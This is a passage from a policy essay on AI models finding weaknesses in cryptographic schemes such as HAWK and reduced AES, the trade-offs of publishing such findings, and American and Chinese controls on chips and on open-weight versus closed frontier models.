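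Anthropic had been much more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a shortened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them put nobody in danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the AES work cost about $100,000 in model usage fees and took researchers several hundred hours to check. Like Bohr's remark about uranium production, this kind of figure helps rivals judge whether they can afford to try. They would also need a comparable model, and Anthropic still restricted access to Mythos.

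The companies' timetable suggests how much delay defenders need. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to replace their vulnerable encryption over several years and now intend to finish in the first half of 2027. AISI expects open-weight models to match today's best public ones during 2027, and the unreleased models that found the weaknesses may take longer to match. So the two companies will probably be ready in time, but organizations with fewer engineers may not be. Replacing encryption also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded.

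The companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. If she is right, withholding the method gives organizations a head start on replacing the old systems, and the value of that head start depends on how many of them use it.

### American and Chinese policy in December 2026

The United States applies its controls unevenly across the routes. It restricts China's access to chipmaking machines and advanced chips, but in January 2026 it issued rules allowing sales of the fairly powerful H200. Toner told Robert Wiblin in an interview that there had been very little agreement about what the chip controls were for. Officials who want to stop China from matching American models will consider the controls a failure, while those who want to limit the size of China's AI industry may not.

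The US government has also accused Chinese companies of distillation and threatened sanctions. It has relied on cooperation to oversee the models themselves. In 2026 the White House introduced a voluntary framework under which the government reviews certain closed frontier models for hacking risks. By the middle of that year the framework reportedly did not cover open models, which nobody can recall once they are released. The review therefore applied only to models whose developers could still monitor customers and withdraw access.

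China's government takes a different position on openness. Xi Jinping supports open-weight models while stressing "human control" over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University notes that Chinese rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic hacking or biological attacks. Chinese officials have also encouraged companies to use domestic chips. If those chips improve, American export controls would become less useful.

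Extending the American review to open models would close part of this gap, but only for developers that take part. The open-weight models closest to the frontier in hacking come from two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai, and the US government has no direct authority over when they release models. Moonshot chose to remove some hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training, while Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. Delaying the release of such models would require the agreement of the companies or the Chinese government.
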